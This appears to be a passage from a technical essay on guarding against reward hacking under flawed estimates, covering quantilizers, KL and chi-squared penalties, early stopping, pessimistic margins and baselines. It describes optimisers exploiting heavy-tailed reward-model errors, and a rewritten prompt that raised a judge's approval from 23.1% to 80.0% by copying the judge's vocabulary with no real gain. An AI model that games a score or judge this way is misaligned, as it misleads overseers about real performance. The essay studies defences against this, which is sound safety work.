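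Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this method the *quantilizer*. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the baseline's options. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that its expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, and that no other method with the same guarantee does better. This applies to any harm that the estimate leaves out, as long as the harm is never negative. The guarantee holds because the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the baseline to pick any given option.

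The earlier example of rare flaws shows why a moderate q can work best. In that example, one policy in 10,000 has a greatly inflated estimate and a true value of −10, while ordinary policies average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

| The planner picks at random from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| The top 10% | 1.7 |
| The top 1% | 2.5 |
| The top 0.1% | 2.1 |
| The top 0.01% | −10.0 |

In the top 1%, only one policy in 100 is flawed, however large the flaws are.

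Taylor's guarantee uses the average error under the baseline, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound uses the root-mean-square error. If every flaw adds exactly 50 points, these are 0.005 and 0.5 points. For the top 1%, Taylor's guarantee then limits the average error to 0.5 points, compared with 5 from Cauchy–Schwarz. But if the builder knows only the root-mean-square error, the average error under the baseline could be as high as 0.5, and Taylor's guarantee would limit the average error in the top 1% only to 50 points. A builder who has measured both errors can use the smaller bound.

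In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor describes this method as a way to plan for the worst case. The planner assumes that its estimate is accurate on average under the baseline, but that the errors fall wherever they would do the most harm. The best response is to quantilize, or to do nothing if even quantilizing can't guarantee a positive result.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when decisions repeat. If the planner picks each year's budget from the top 1%, a sequence of three budgets can be a million times as likely as under the baseline. To avoid this, the planner would have to choose complete plans, which makes it harder to respond to unforeseen events. The LessWrong wiki page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

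### Why a KL penalty can fail

Language-model training usually limits the search with a penalty instead. The program maximises the average estimate minus β times the KL divergence from the baseline, where β sets the penalty's strength. The divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, so it grows slowly even when some weights are very large.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely if estimates have a heavy upper tail, meaning that high values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Heavy-tailed errors can cause this even if the true values have a light tail. Suppose the scale has no upper limit, and under the baseline an error exceeds t points with probability 1/t³. A planner could behave in one of these ways:

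- It gives a probability of 0.1% to plans with errors above 10,000. Its average error rises by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.02.
- It gives a probability of 0.001% to plans with errors above 1,000,000. Its average error again rises by about 15 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0003.

The planner can raise its average estimate to any level with almost no penalty by going further into the tail. Its true performance stays close to the baseline's because it behaves like the baseline nearly all the time.

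Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, the true value keeps rising as the builder weakens the penalty. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each plan's baseline probability by exp(estimate/β). If the estimate is the sum of a value and an independent error, this factor is the product of one term for the value and one for the error, so the planner favours high values just as it would without errors.

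Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for text with a very high score. Using the best text from that search in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

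Gao and colleagues found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers the true value of the chosen options. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, true values are normally distributed and the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but only mediocre options have any error. Under very strict selection, the chosen options are no better than average, so light-tailed errors are not enough to make a KL penalty safe.

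### Penalising the mean squared weight

The chi-squared divergence is the mean squared weight minus 1, so a penalty on it limits the quantity in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. In the heavy-tailed example the errors have a finite variance, so a policy needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300 to raise the average error by 15 points. If the variance were infinite, this penalty would not guarantee a limit on the average error either.

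The two penalties also differ on a bounded scale like the city's. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has an estimate 20 points above all the others, and the builder sets each penalty so that the planner picks that plan about 1.5% of the time. With the same settings, if the estimate were 40 points above the others, the probability would rise to 69% under the KL penalty but only 3% under the chi-squared penalty, because a plan's weight grows exponentially with its estimate under the KL penalty and linearly under the chi-squared penalty.

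Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a bound that starts from the correlation r between the estimate and the true value under the baseline. Measured in standard deviations under the baseline,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ estimated gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The proof splits the estimate into a part that follows the true value and a remainder, and applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder. If estimates are normal and r is 0.9, picking from the top 10% guarantees a gain of 0.5 standard deviations, but picking from the top 1% guarantees nothing. At r = 0.99, the top 1% guarantees a gain of about 1.3.

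The result also applies to states and actions instead of whole futures, which can tighten the bound greatly over long horizons. The weights are then the state ratios described earlier, multiplied by a single year's action weight. Suppose the planner's root-mean-square error in scoring a year's welfare is 0.005 under the old policy, which amounts to 0.5 points over unlimited time. If clinics and buses wear out after 10 years, the mean squared weight for the 60/40 policy is at most about 1.54, so the bound is 0.62 points instead of 4,000. This bound covers only errors in scoring each year. If the simulator wrongly predicts which states the policy leads to, the weights themselves are wrong.

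Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a policy can act much like the baseline and still get very different results. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties based only on actions can guarantee a gain.

The table compares the penalties on five tasks where maximising a flawed measure does harm. In the traffic task, for example, the measure is average speed, and an unrestricted policy raises it by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. Each figure is the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

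| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering plants | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
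| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Both penalties prevented the collapse in every task, and the chi-squared penalty did better each time, though for the language model the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. In the pandemic task a KL penalty on states did best, at −10.24, but achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These results are a best case, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a builder usually can't observe.

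### Stopping early

A builder can also stop the search before it reaches the highest estimate. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to derive a rule for when to stop. The paper represents each policy as a point in a many-dimensional space, whose coordinates are the discounted time the policy spends in each combination of state and action. The estimated reward and the true reward are directions in that space. The search first moves in the estimated direction. When it reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, it has to follow the edge, which may lead away from the true direction.

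The rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two directions. If θ is 20°, a move is certain to do no harm only if it points within 70° of the estimated direction. The estimated gain from such a move is at least sin 20°, or 34%, of the largest estimated gain possible for a move of that length. The planner stops when the next move's estimated gain would fall below that share.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds with random rewards, which gave 30,400 data points. Without the rule, searching harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. In the other cases, searching harder never lowered the true reward, so stopping early could only reduce it or leave it unchanged.

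If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as that of an unrestricted search. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a slower but more accurate evaluation of the true reward. The city planner could use long, fresh rollouts to measure errors in its value head, but these can't measure the angle between the simulated city and the real one.

### Pessimistic estimates

A *pessimistic* planner subtracts a margin of error from each policy's estimate and picks the policy with the highest result. With estimates of 62 ± 5 and 60 ± 1, it compares 57 with 59 and picks the second policy.

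This can give a much better guarantee than a uniform bound. Let m(π) be a margin that covers the error for policy π, let b be the best policy, and let c be the one the planner picks. Then

J(c) ≥ Ĵ(c) − m(c) ≥ Ĵ(b) − m(b) ≥ J(b) − 2m(b)

The regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best policy. Strange policies can have margins of 50 points without weakening the guarantee, provided that the planner's calculations use margins that large. However, the planner avoids good policies that it can't measure well.

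Karwowski and colleagues give a version for their geometric setting, adding a penalty that makes the planner choose the policy with the best worst case over every true reward within the angle θ. Unlike their stopping rule, it considers all policies, including those off the search path.

Limiting the search this way depends on reliable margins. A common method trains several value heads and uses their disagreement as the margin, but value heads trained on the same simulator can all make the same mistake, and the margin would then be too narrow.

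### Soft maximisation

The robot in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper limits its search by choosing actions at random, with better actions more likely. It chooses each action with probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's long-term value, which is negative, and β is 5 in the experiment. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule partly to let the robot explore and partly because their measure of power might miss something important.

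The method protects well against small errors but poorly against large ones. Suppose 1,000 actions are worth −1 each and a flawed action appears to be worth −0.5. A full maximiser always picks the flawed action, while the soft version picks it about 3% of the time. If the flawed action appears to be worth −0.1, the soft version picks it 99% of the time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10 actions would choose it 10% of the time in both cases.

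Soft maximisation is equivalent to applying a KL penalty to the logarithm of the value, with uniformly random actions as the baseline. It therefore has the same weakness as that penalty when errors are large. Random actions are also a poor baseline for a city, because nobody would accept budgets chosen at random.

### Why distance alone doesn't rank methods

The older work mostly concerned systems that choose actions or train a model's weights. A language model can also exploit a flawed score if a program selects among its answers or rewrites its instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares weight training, answer selection and instruction rewriting. Its distance-based bound has the same form as Ding and Wang's. Moving from the baseline to a new policy changes the average error by at most M√(KL/2), where M is the width of the range of possible errors.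 For the city planner M is 200, so keeping this bound to 1 point would require a KL divergence of at most 0.00005, which would leave the planner almost no freedom. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows much more movement when large errors are rare under the baseline, because it uses the measured size of the errors instead of their greatest possible size.

Wahi warns that such bounds do not show which method is safer. In one example, the baseline picks among three worthless outputs with equal probability, but the score gives the second output a 1. One method can shift the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a KL divergence of 0.280. Another can shift them only to 33%, 40% and 27%, a divergence of 0.013. The second method overestimates its results by 0.40, compared with at most 0.33 for the first, because its small shift is towards the overrated output.

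Wahi calculates exact results for a system with five possible outputs and a baseline true reward of 0.31, but runs no new language-model experiments. When the score overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n sampling first raises the true reward to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows. A more restricted method, which stands in for rewriting a prompt within limits, ends with a true reward of 0.60. But when the score overrates a worthless output that the baseline already produces half the time, the restricted method's true reward falls to 0.04, because staying close to the baseline can't correct for a scoring error on the baseline's most common output.

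These calculations illustrate the geometric point clearly, but they don't measure how often either case occurs in real systems. Wahi also cites a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. A limit on the number of edits might not have prevented this, because a single line can change a model's behaviour considerably.

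Besides the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described, the true reward can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to Wahi's summary of a 2025 analysis of selection methods by Khalaf and colleagues. Because the reward can fall from the start, a builder can't assume that a little optimisation is always safe.

### Finding an acceptable baseline

The main objection to all methods that use a baseline is that the baseline must itself be acceptable and must produce good plans reasonably often. The first requirement is demanding, because picking from the top 1% of plans could multiply the baseline's risk of disaster by 100. A risk of 1 in a million could become 1 in 10,000, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 could become 1 in 10.

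Good plans also have to be common enough for a mild search to find them. In the bus example, a random baseline funds buses five times in a row in 1 of 243 plans. If the root-mean-square error is 0.5, selecting that fraction of plans gives a bound of 7.8 points, which is less than the 20 points that the bus network gains. But a programme that needs 20 particular budgets in a row appears in only one of 3.5 billion random plans, and the bound is then about 30,000 points.

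One reply is to choose a better baseline. If past governments completed such programmes in 10% of their plans, the same bound would be only 1.6 points. Such a baseline also gives low probability to bizarre plans. MIRI uses this to answer the concern that a quantilizer might hand its decisions to an unrestricted maximiser, which will rarely happen if plans to do so are very rare in the baseline. But no government has adopted a 459-year plan, so a model would have to invent most of the baseline, and the invented plans could be unacceptable too.

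The planner could also search in stages. It would first select from the top 10% of plans, and the builder would then test the estimate on the selected plans and use them as the next baseline. Three stages would reach the top 0.1% of the original plans. If the root-mean-square error stays at 0.5, each stage adds at most 1.6 points of error, compared with 15.8 for going directly to the top 0.1%. Karwowski and colleagues suggest something similar for their stopping rule, in which the system collects more information about the true reward when it can no longer be sure that the next move helps.

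A limited search can therefore improve on past governments without a proof that covers every policy, as the third theorem of Marklund and colleagues also suggests. But each stage removes only errors that the builder's tests can detect. If the tests run in the same simulator as the search, no stage will remove a flaw in the simulator, and the selected plans can increasingly depend on it.
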